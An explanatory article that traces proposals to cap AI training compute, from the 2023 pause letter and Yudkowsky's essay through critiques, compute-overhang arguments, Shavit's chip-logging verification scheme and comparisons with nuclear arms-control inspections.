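# From the 2023 AI Pause Calls to Treaty Drafts Capping Training Compute

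## What is a training-compute cap, and why limit computing power?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation, measured in arithmetic steps. The rule applies before the model exists, so a developer who obeys it never builds a model that would exceed the cap.

The idea gained a public following in 2023. That March, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause, meaning a short halt of stated length to their largest training runs. By November 2025, researchers and campaigners had drafted treaties that go much further. These would impose a moratorium, a legal halt that lasts indefinitely or until some condition is met, on training that exceeds a numerical compute limit.

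### Training runs, chips and FLOP

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) explains that nobody sets the parameters by hand. An optimisation method does it, which is partly why even the developers understand the result poorly. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Most of the work happens in pre-training, where the model picks up general abilities from a vast body of data. Post-training follows, using narrower material or feedback from people. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's question.

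Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step on a chip. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

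AI chips are processors built to do many calculations in parallel. The most common type, the GPU, was originally designed for computer graphics. An Nvidia A100 running at full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Large models need thousands of times that, so developers link many chips into a cluster to train one model.

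How long does a run take? The standard formula, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives among others, multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The same paper takes 30 per cent as a reasonable baseline, while *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1.

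A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly an Nvidia H100), performs 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With ten times the chips the run would take three days, and with a tenth of them, nine and a half months. If the 1,000 chips ran at 30 per cent utilisation instead, it would take 39 days.

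A cap on total FLOP differs from a cap on cluster size, because a developer with few chips can still exceed the FLOP cap by training for longer. An inspector can calculate the most training a site could have done from the number and type of its chips and how long they have run, without reading the developer's code.

Definitions of the total differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. When they wrote, post-training usually meant fine-tuning, which typically added about 1 per cent. So many downstream developers also fine-tune models that measuring the total again each time would be impractical. Under a recital to the European Union's AI Act, the total instead includes all computation used to improve a model before release, including to generate synthetic training data.

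### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

The link between compute and ability is empirical. Researchers measure a language model's error at predicting the next word, called the loss, and find that it falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters increase. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. These "scaling laws" let developers forecast the improvement from a larger run before paying for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350 million times in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, with the computation a dollar buys doubling only every two years or more. Most of the remaining growth came from spending on larger clusters.

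A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a new ability, though. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but larger ones scored well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps appear only because answers are marked right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Others reply that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, such as whether a sum is correct or a car crashes.

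If abilities can appear without warning, that uncertainty is a reason to stop short of untried scales, but it is equally a reason to doubt that any particular cap marks the point of danger. A fixed cap also becomes outdated as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

### Why compute looked easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to a model, along with data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues made the most detailed case for governing AI through it, in February 2024, nearly a year after the first calls for a pause. Their argument rests on four properties. Large amounts of compute are detectable; they are excludable, in that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them; they are quantifiable; and few firms make the hardware. The paper rates the alternatives on the same four points, with skilled people ("talent")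 as a secondary input:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. While one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. But once somebody publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

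Concentration may be the most important of the four, because it means a handful of governments could control the supply. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

The paper names several gaps in the case. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing, and most of them are not training anything. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its AI workload. Detection will get even harder if developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

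Most law applies only after someone uses a technology harmfully, but Sastry and colleagues give a reason to intervene during training, which is that a finished model is hard to contain. Training takes thousands of chips, but a single copy runs on perhaps a few dozen, and thieves can steal the parameters and run them out of any regulator's sight. Some risks could also arise inside the company before it releases anything. This is a good argument for overseeing training, but it does not by itself establish that a government should forbid training, and the paper does not say so. The paper describes a dozen possible policies, from a registry of chips to joint international projects, and its 19 authors differ considerably over which, if any, would be desirable.

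### Reporting rules, licences and prohibitions

Discussions of "compute thresholds" often conflate three kinds of law that treat a developer very differently. Suppose a company plans a training run above the law's threshold.

Under a reporting rule, a company must tell the government about its training but can carry on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of planned and ongoing training and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act goes further and has a lower threshold. Companies above it must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but they do not need permission to train.

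Under a licensing system, a company applies to an authority, which examines its safety measures. The company may lawfully begin training or release only after the authority approves. Critics object that licensing would protect large incumbents from competition, concentrate power, and tempt the regulated firms to capture the regulator.

A training-compute cap in the strict sense is a prohibition. Companies cannot apply for permission to exceed it, and a training run above the cap is unlawful however careful the company is, unless the rule changes. Many proposals combine prohibition with oversight by setting one threshold above which nobody may train and a lower one above which training needs supervision.

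The distinction matters because a badly placed threshold does much more harm in a prohibition than in a reporting rule. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They consider compute too crude a proxy for risk to determine on its own which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. If a reporting rule catches a harmless model, the company loses some time on paperwork, but a prohibition would keep the model from being built, so no later test could show that it was harmless.

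Defenders of a prohibition answer that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before the run starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Heim and Koessler themselves count this in favour of compute. People who think training itself may be dangerous need a measure that is available beforehand, and there are few others.

### What existed before March 2023

The idea of regulating AI through hardware was at least five years old by 2023. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that chip production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and less able to escape regulation. His warning that this advantage might not last has held up well. New methods could reduce the need for compute, he noted, and restrictions on hardware would give researchers a motive to find them. He considered export controls,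 industrial policy and technical standards, but did not propose a cap on training compute.

Governments were already using some of these instruments. In 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese sites connected with the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further and barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and the equipment for making them. These controls restrict who may buy hardware in order to slow a rival down, but they do not limit what American companies may train.

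The comparison with arms control also came early. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked how states might avoid or end a race to build advanced AI. He expected agreement to be more likely when the parties share a strong common interest and trust one another, the terms are simple, compliance is easy to verify, and cheating brings little gain to the cheater and little danger to others. He thought AI was a harder case than other technologies on most of these counts. He was more hopeful about common interest, if states came to see racing as a threat to their existence. He was also more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standard of past arms races, though this second reason has held up less well.

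Dafoe also sketched four international bodies of increasing strength. The mildest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest, the "Atomic Development Authority" model, would control the dangerous materials directly and hold a monopoly on developing the technology. Its name recalls the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. Dafoe listed the failure of those plans among the episodes to study, along with the success of the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

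Dafoe's agenda also mentions compute in another passage, which asks whether leading developers should close off research or assets so that rivals cannot catch up. This would preserve the leaders' advantage rather than stop all developers. Llerena cited these pages in September 2023 to support common international safety rules.

### Main texts, March 2023 to November 2025

- March 2023: *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*
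- 22 March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*
- 29 March 2023: *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*
- July 2023: *Frontier AI Regulation*
- October 2023: *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*
- October 2023: *Taking Control*
- November 2023: *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*
- March 2025: *Keep the Future Human*
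- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*

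## What did the calls of March 2023 ask for?

The public argument over halting AI training began with two texts that appeared on 29 March 2023. An open letter asked AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for at least six months. An essay in *TIME* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for a worldwide halt with no end date. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned for about 20 years that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He also proposed a ceiling on training compute, which the letter did not. Neither text specified an amount of compute.

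### The open letter, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, a week before the press covered it. The institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn reported on the letter for *Fortune* in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The count has since passed 31,000.

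The central request was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

The letter called for a pause of at least six months but gave no rule for ending it. It also set two standards that a developer might never meet. Developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and shared safety protocols should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent for the second standard, but their standard is much lower, requiring only that a system pose no unreasonable safety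 risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but thought the first standard came close to a ban in practice. So it is hard to tell whether the signatories wanted a six-month pause or an open-ended one.

The proposed pause covered only training. Companies could keep selling and refining their existing models, and the letter encouraged them to make those models more accurate, interpretable and robust. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to spend the six months on such improvements, redirect its spare computing power to GPT-4, and then train a better GPT-5 than it could have trained in March.

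The letter also did not name the "key actors". The institute's FAQ mentions only a very small pool of developers with the necessary capability. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, suggested that the pool might contain only OpenAI, since most labs could not have trained a model larger than GPT-4 within six months even without a pause.

During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write the safety protocols, and independent auditors would oversee them. Developers would also work with policymakers on seven longer-term measures, including a regulator for AI, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The only measure that concerns compute is "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, with no limit on either.

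### The sentence borrowed from OpenAI

The letter's strongest passage on compute quotes *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post in which OpenAI discussed its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. The post said that at some point, independent review before training might become important, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The letter responds, "We agree. That point is now."

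The institute's letter cited OpenAI's concession that developers might one day restrain compute together, but it requested a six-month pause instead of the limit on growth that OpenAI had in mind. A limit on growth lets training runs keep getting larger, but more slowly. Runs were then doubling about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. An agreement to double only once a year would still have allowed a fourfold increase over the same period. A six-month pause stops growth completely and then lets it resume at any speed.

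The letter does not include the next two sentences of OpenAI's post. In them, OpenAI calls for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale. The second idea resembles the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. OpenAI also wrote in the post that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable.

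### "More powerful" or "larger"?

Kahn immediately noticed that the letter neither defined a model's power nor gave a method of verifying the pause. The institute also described the pause inconsistently. Its FAQ of 31 March describes a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", while Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of the same day, wrote of a pause on training "large models".

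A model with fewer parameters, the usual measure of size, can often outperform a larger one if its developer trains it on more or better data. "More powerful" refers to what a finished model can do, so a company deciding in April whether to begin a training run could not have applied that standard to the planned model.

The institute addressed this problem in its FAQ, answering that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold. This was the outline of a compute cap, but it didn't specify a number. GPT-4's training compute was the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's technical report disclosed neither the model's compute nor its size, so outsiders could only have estimated the figure. The FAQ is dated 31 March, but the institute kept updating it as questions came in, so this answer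 may have been added later.

The letter's closest thing to a way of checking compliance was its call to track large pools of computing power. But the institute conceded in the FAQ that its governance measures would take longer than six months to put in place. The pause was supposed to give governments time to build the tracking system, so the system could not have been ready to check compliance with it.

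### Yudkowsky's essay

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thought the letter was a step in the right direction but refused to sign it because it asked for too little. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman intelligence safe, even just in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from their failures as engineers in other fields do, because the first failure with a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

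The second premise matters most. If it holds, even a long pause is useful only if researchers solve the problem before it ends. Someone who instead expects dangerous failures to appear first in weaker systems, where people survive and correct them, has a reason to prefer the plan OpenAI set out in February, to release successive models and learn from each.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train a system. The moratorium would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. If it began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage, and multinational agreements would stop the prohibited work from moving abroad. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from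 the internet, but he would drop it if it complicated the plan at all. As a last resort, states would destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The ceiling would also move down over the years to keep pace with better algorithms. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* years. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the ceiling must follow

ceiling after *t* years = starting ceiling × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

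If *h* is one year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years and to about 10^21 after ten. Five Nvidia A100 chips running at full rated speed can perform 10^21 operations in about a week. These figures are only illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave neither a starting value nor a rate. But under his rule, a ceiling that at first restrained only a few giant companies would eventually restrain university departments too, and inspectors would have to look for clusters far too small to detect by their electricity use.

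| | Open letter | Yudkowsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Object | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | All large training runs and large GPU clusters |
| Measure | None; the FAQ suggests training compute | Training compute, with a ceiling that falls; no figure |
| Exceptions | Existing models and all other AI research | None for states or militaries; perhaps narrow AI for biology |
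| Enforcer | The laboratories, with governments as a fallback | Governments, under multinational agreements |

Yudkowsky was openly replying to the letter, but the letter contains no equivalent of his ceiling. The threshold in the institute's FAQ resembles his ceiling, but the institute did not credit it to anyone.

### Critics who disputed the aim

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who already thought AI harmful. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote that paper, objected to how the letter used it. She wrote on Twitter that the harms concerned the concentration of power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the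 letter would feed hype and probably benefit the companies it meant to restrain. Kahn reported both criticisms. The institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about present harms, and that work on one kind of danger did not exclude work on the other. That reply is fair, but a pause on future models would not address the harms of existing ones.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wanted a principle that would justify a halt to AI without also condemning technologies that few people regret. He observed that radio helped Hitler rise, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should have stopped engineers from building stronger transmitters. Without such a principle, the case for a halt depends on whether AI poses a near-term risk unlike anything before it except perhaps nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky plainly believed it did. The letter's case is weaker here because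 it puts propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as the loss of control over civilisation.

A post on Planned Obsolescence supported slowing AI development but had doubts about the letter. It argued that laboratories should instead commit to an outside audit for dangerous capabilities at each new generation of models, and that a pause would matter most when the next model could make humans obsolete. A halt would then depend on the model's abilities, which someone would have to forecast before training began.

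### Would rivals stop?

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, and he thought governments pausing technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set an awful precedent. The economist Tyler Cowen warned about losing to China.

The institute answered in its FAQ that nobody wins by building an unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable system, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The first answer persuades only those who already share the institute's view of the danger, because a government that expects to control the system sees an advantage in building it. The second works only for a short pause, which is why Yudkowsky needed China in the agreement from early on.

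The institute also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the conference they and government experts prohibited some of these experiments and wrote rules for the rest. The precedent shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, but those scientists had no large commercial industry waiting on the results.

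Competition within the United States raised a different worry. If OpenAI alone had to stop, other laboratories could spend the six months training models as large as GPT-4, and OpenAI might then attempt an even bigger run to recover its lead. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that this would make AI less safe, because a leader can slow down when a system begins to look dangerous only if it has no close rivals. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He expected OpenAI to lose little of its lead in six months, since it would keep gathering data and improving its techniques. Barnett's argument also matters only if the leader would later give up some of its lead for safety, and nothing obliged OpenAI to do so.

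### The compute overhang

Another objection concerns what happens when a pause ends. The forum essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the compute overhang, which is roughly the computing power that developers could use for training but do not.

A comment under the Planned Obsolescence post gives Barnett's version of the argument. Larger training runs and better algorithms both drive progress. The pause proposed in the letter would stop larger runs while algorithms and chips kept improving. Once it ended, a developer could use the improved algorithms and the accumulated hardware in one run much larger than any before. Ordinarily no company can multiply its training compute by, say, a million in a short time, and Barnett thought this was probably why progress came in increments. A sudden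 jump would be harder to predict and to cope with.

If the compute available for training kept doubling every six months, the jump would be twofold after a six-month pause and about 1,000-fold after a five-year ban. Barnett's millionfold jump would take ten years. But that growth depended mostly on rising spending, and companies would have less reason to buy clusters they could not use for training. If spending stayed level and only the price of computation fell, halving every two years at best, the overhang after five years would be less than sixfold.

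So the objection is weak against the letter but much stronger against a long ban. Mowshowitz said much the same at the time, and the institute did not discuss overhang in its FAQ. Some people proposed extending the ban or lifting it slowly. Barnett answered that a ban can end abruptly whatever its supporters intend, for instance if a war breaks out and the United States wants powerful AI to win it. Fear of the jump would also lead people to prolong the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger. Yudkowsky's plan is open to this objection because it has no end date. But it would also close the clusters in which an overhang builds up, which the letter would have left running.

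OpenAI had used the same idea for a different purpose, to argue for reaching AGI soon. One reason it gave, in a passage of the February post that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, was that an early arrival would come with less of an overhang and therefore a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. Readers of that forum post disagreed about what this meant. One took it to mean that, after ten years' delay, a dangerous system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Another thought the overhang would be largest if AGI came early, while developers were still spending far less than they could.

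OpenAI's later conduct made its reasoning look self-serving. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts that reasoning with the chief executive's plans to expand chip production, which would increase the supply of computing power. The writer later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This is evidence about OpenAI's motives, but Barnett's argument does not depend on them.

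### What the laboratories did

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn published his report. A day later, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) still found little response from them. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI researchers, called the debate helpful but made no commitments. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but OpenAI did not promise to refrain from starting.

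No pause followed. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Mowshowitz thought in March that a pause would be valuable almost entirely as a symbol, because laboratories that had cooperated once on something small would find it easier to cooperate on something hard. By that standard, the failure to get even a token agreement mattered more than the loss of the six-month pause itself.

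### Questions left to later drafters

To turn either text into law, a government would have had to set a numerical limit and decide what counts towards it. Further training of GPT-4 would have been hard to classify, because the letter encouraged it but it could produce a system more powerful than GPT-4 without a new large run. Someone would have needed the right to inspect data centres from the first day of the halt. Yudkowsky's proposal also needed a body to decide how fast the ceiling should fall, and he named only the United States and China as parties to the agreement.

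The calls also left questions about how a pause would end. Barnett criticised the letter for lacking a clear rule on what would follow the six months. Yudkowsky estimated how long safety research might take, but did not say who would judge whether it had succeeded. The overhang makes ending a long ban harder, because whoever lifts it must also decide how much of the accumulated hardware developers may use at once.

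## Why did researchers think a cap could be checked?

The calls of March 2023 did not explain how anyone could check whether a laboratory had paused. A possible answer had appeared two days before the date on the open letter, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which described how governments could check what large numbers of AI chips have been training. (Chinchilla is a language model that the laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022.) The scheme would serve any rule about large training runs, from a required safety test to a limit on size, though Shavit did not argue for a cap. He meant it for governments policing companies as well as for rival states watching each other.

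Shavit wanted inspectors to be highly confident that nobody had used a large stock of specialised chips to break the rules. He also wanted to leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and methods secret. These aims conflict because the easiest way to check a training run is to look at everything the developer did.

### What the chip would record

While a chip trains a model, it must hold the model's parameters, also called weights, in its memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, would occasionally save a snapshot of those weights for an inspector to retrieve later. A very large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip would save only its own piece.

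The snapshot need not reveal the model, because the chip can store a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer keeps the weights. If an inspector later asks what the chip held on a certain day, the developer has to produce weights that give the same hash.

The log proves only that a chip held certain numbers at a certain time. The inspector needs the developer's own records to determine how much computation produced those numbers and whether the chip was training the model or running it.

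### How a developer would account for a run

During training, the developer would save a transcript consisting of the training data, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights from successive stages of the run). The developer would then claim that this transcript describes the run that produced the snapshots on the chips.

To test the claim, the inspector picks a few stretches of the transcript at random and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. The resulting weights should match the developer's. The snapshots on the chips should also match the weights at the corresponding points, and a snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of an undeclared one. Both sides would do this on computers they trust, so that the inspector can check the claim without getting a copy of the model.

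Once inspectors trust the transcript, they can check a cap with simple arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The difficult part is preventing forgery. Shavit called this problem "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". It is a variant of an earlier problem, Proof-of-Learning, in which someone proves that they did the work of training a model. Shavit's version is harder because a state hiding a forbidden run might use more computation on the forgery than it used on the run. Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult because small rounding differences between chips accumulate, so the inspector must tolerate slight mismatches without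 accepting a forgery.

### Tracing the chips

These checks fail if a developer owns chips that the inspectors do not know about, so Shavit proposes monitoring the supply chain and keeping a directory of who owns each chip. Because few factories make advanced chips, each chip could be registered when it leaves the factory. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and owners would report sales and transfers.

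On a visit, inspectors would choose chip identifiers at random from the site's list and ask the operator to produce those chips. If the operator could not, the chips might have gone somewhere undeclared. If the chips were there, the inspectors could read their logs and look for signs of tampering.

### How many chips would inspectors have to sample?

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, so Shavit calculated how large a sample they would need. The underlying logic is that of any random check. If a fraction *f* of the chips carries traces of a forbidden run, then

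chance that *n* random samples all miss it = (1 − *f*)^*n*

In one of Shavit's cases, the forbidden run takes 10^25 FLOP on chips from a stock of 100,000. He found that inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year, which is under 1 per cent of the stock, or about 15 chips a week.

A rough calculation, simpler than Shavit's own equation, shows why so few samples are enough. A chip running constantly at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 3.15 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy at least 317 such chips all year, or 0.317 per cent of the stock. Inspectors taking 771 samples would have a 0.99683^771 chance of missing all of them, or about 9 per cent. At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, the run would need 793 chips, and the chance of missing them all would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

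The number of samples inspectors need rises in proportion to the stock of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the run. For a run of 10^24 FLOP among the same 100,000 chips, they would need about 7,700 samples a year. Lowering the ceiling over time, as Yudkowsky wanted, would therefore require more and more samples.

These odds assume that every chip in the run has saved a snapshot and that nobody has altered it. In 2023 no one could guarantee either. Chips did not have firmware that logged weights in this way, and such firmware would have had to withstand an owner with physical possession of the chip and perhaps a government's resources. Researchers had no transcript check known to resist a determined forger. No one kept a directory of chips, and many thousands had already left the factory. Shavit presented his design as a way to break one large problem into several narrow ones,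 some of which were still open research questions.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Even a perfect technical scheme would fail if states refused to let inspectors in. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (April 2023), Baker examined whether checking AI chips would demand more of states than they had already accepted over nuclear weapons. He concluded that it would not, provided that certain preparations came first. He relied on Shavit for the technical design and did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team.

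Several precedents from nuclear agreements apply to a compute cap. Nearly all states have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These states could presumably accept disclosing the locations of their data centres too. Inspectors have also worked close to military secrets without seeing them. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host would open the front of a missile but keep a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

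Accounting for uranium is the closest parallel to a chip registry. Baker sketched a registry in which states would report every advanced AI chip, and every machine for making them, to an international organisation. Inspectors would monitor what chip factories buy and produce, and would visit data centres at short notice to check randomly chosen chips against the registry. Satellites, intelligence services and informants would look for undeclared sites. By Baker's count, the system would have at least five overlapping checks against hidden stocks of chips and three against tampering.

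Baker also thought checking a cap would be affordable. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 field inspections a year, while estimates of the number of large data centres worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, and not all of those had cutting-edge AI chips. Even at the highest estimate, the same number of inspections would have covered every site nearly three times a year. Baker concluded that direct costs would be lower than for nuclear inspections or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as large.

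Other parts of the nuclear experience do not apply to AI. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but training a model leaves no such trace. No nuclear treaty required inspectors to work out what a computer had been calculating. Nuclear negotiators had also seen what the bomb could do, whereas some of the risks from AI were still speculative. Baker saw one clear advantage for AI, which is that far fewer suppliers make advanced chips than produce and process uranium.

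### How good is the nuclear record?

Baker divided the nuclear agreements into three groups: treaties against the spread of weapons, American–Soviet and later American–Russian limits on arsenals, and bans on testing. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. For example, the monitoring network for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known explosions.

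Earlier and weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's original agreements focused on facilities that states had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while those agreements were in force. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to declared sites, and inspectors found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. States then agreed on Additional Protocols, which gave the IAEA much wider powers to look for undeclared facilities and cut the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two.

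The stronger systems have a good record, but they have faced only a few real tests. Baker himself described the Additional Protocols as nearly untested against secret weapons work. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret facilities in four countries, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. If AI inspectors depend on such tips as heavily, states without strong intelligence services will have to trust the states that have them.

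Nuclear verification could also be slow and still be useful. The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the missile in question. Baker thought the Americans had probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. But a large training run takes weeks or months, and the resulting model is easy to copy. Inspectors who took five years to find a forbidden run would be too late to stop the model from spreading.

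### How much preparation would a treaty need?

Baker described the necessary lead time in terms of the work that had to be done. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system with powers that could expand quickly once the political will arose.

The nuclear history suggests how long the second task can take. The IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. Over the 1960s they grew to cover all declared facilities in a state, and in the 1990s they expanded in many states to undeclared ones. Reforms that needed only a majority vote moved fairly quickly, but those that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer, and some states still have not adopted them. Baker therefore advises building a modest system early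 and writing room for expansion into it.

A halt in 2023 would have had to start with cruder methods and the parties would have had to accept much uncertainty about one another.

### Can inspectors single out dangerous work?

Sceptics reject the comparison with uranium. Apart from bombs, uranium has one main use, making electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore everybody who uses the power. AI chips have an enormous range of legitimate uses and users. The sceptics argue that no known mechanism can single out the excessively risky jobs while leaving other users' privacy and freedom intact. One specialist in AI workloads, who had advised the United States government on its chip export controls, had shared Shavit's hope. After looking for such a mechanism for many months, the specialist concluded that there was probably none.

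The objection is also political, because whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would hold great power over everyone else and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The specialist still supported some export controls and some checks on who buys chips, but thought the danger grew as controls became stricter.

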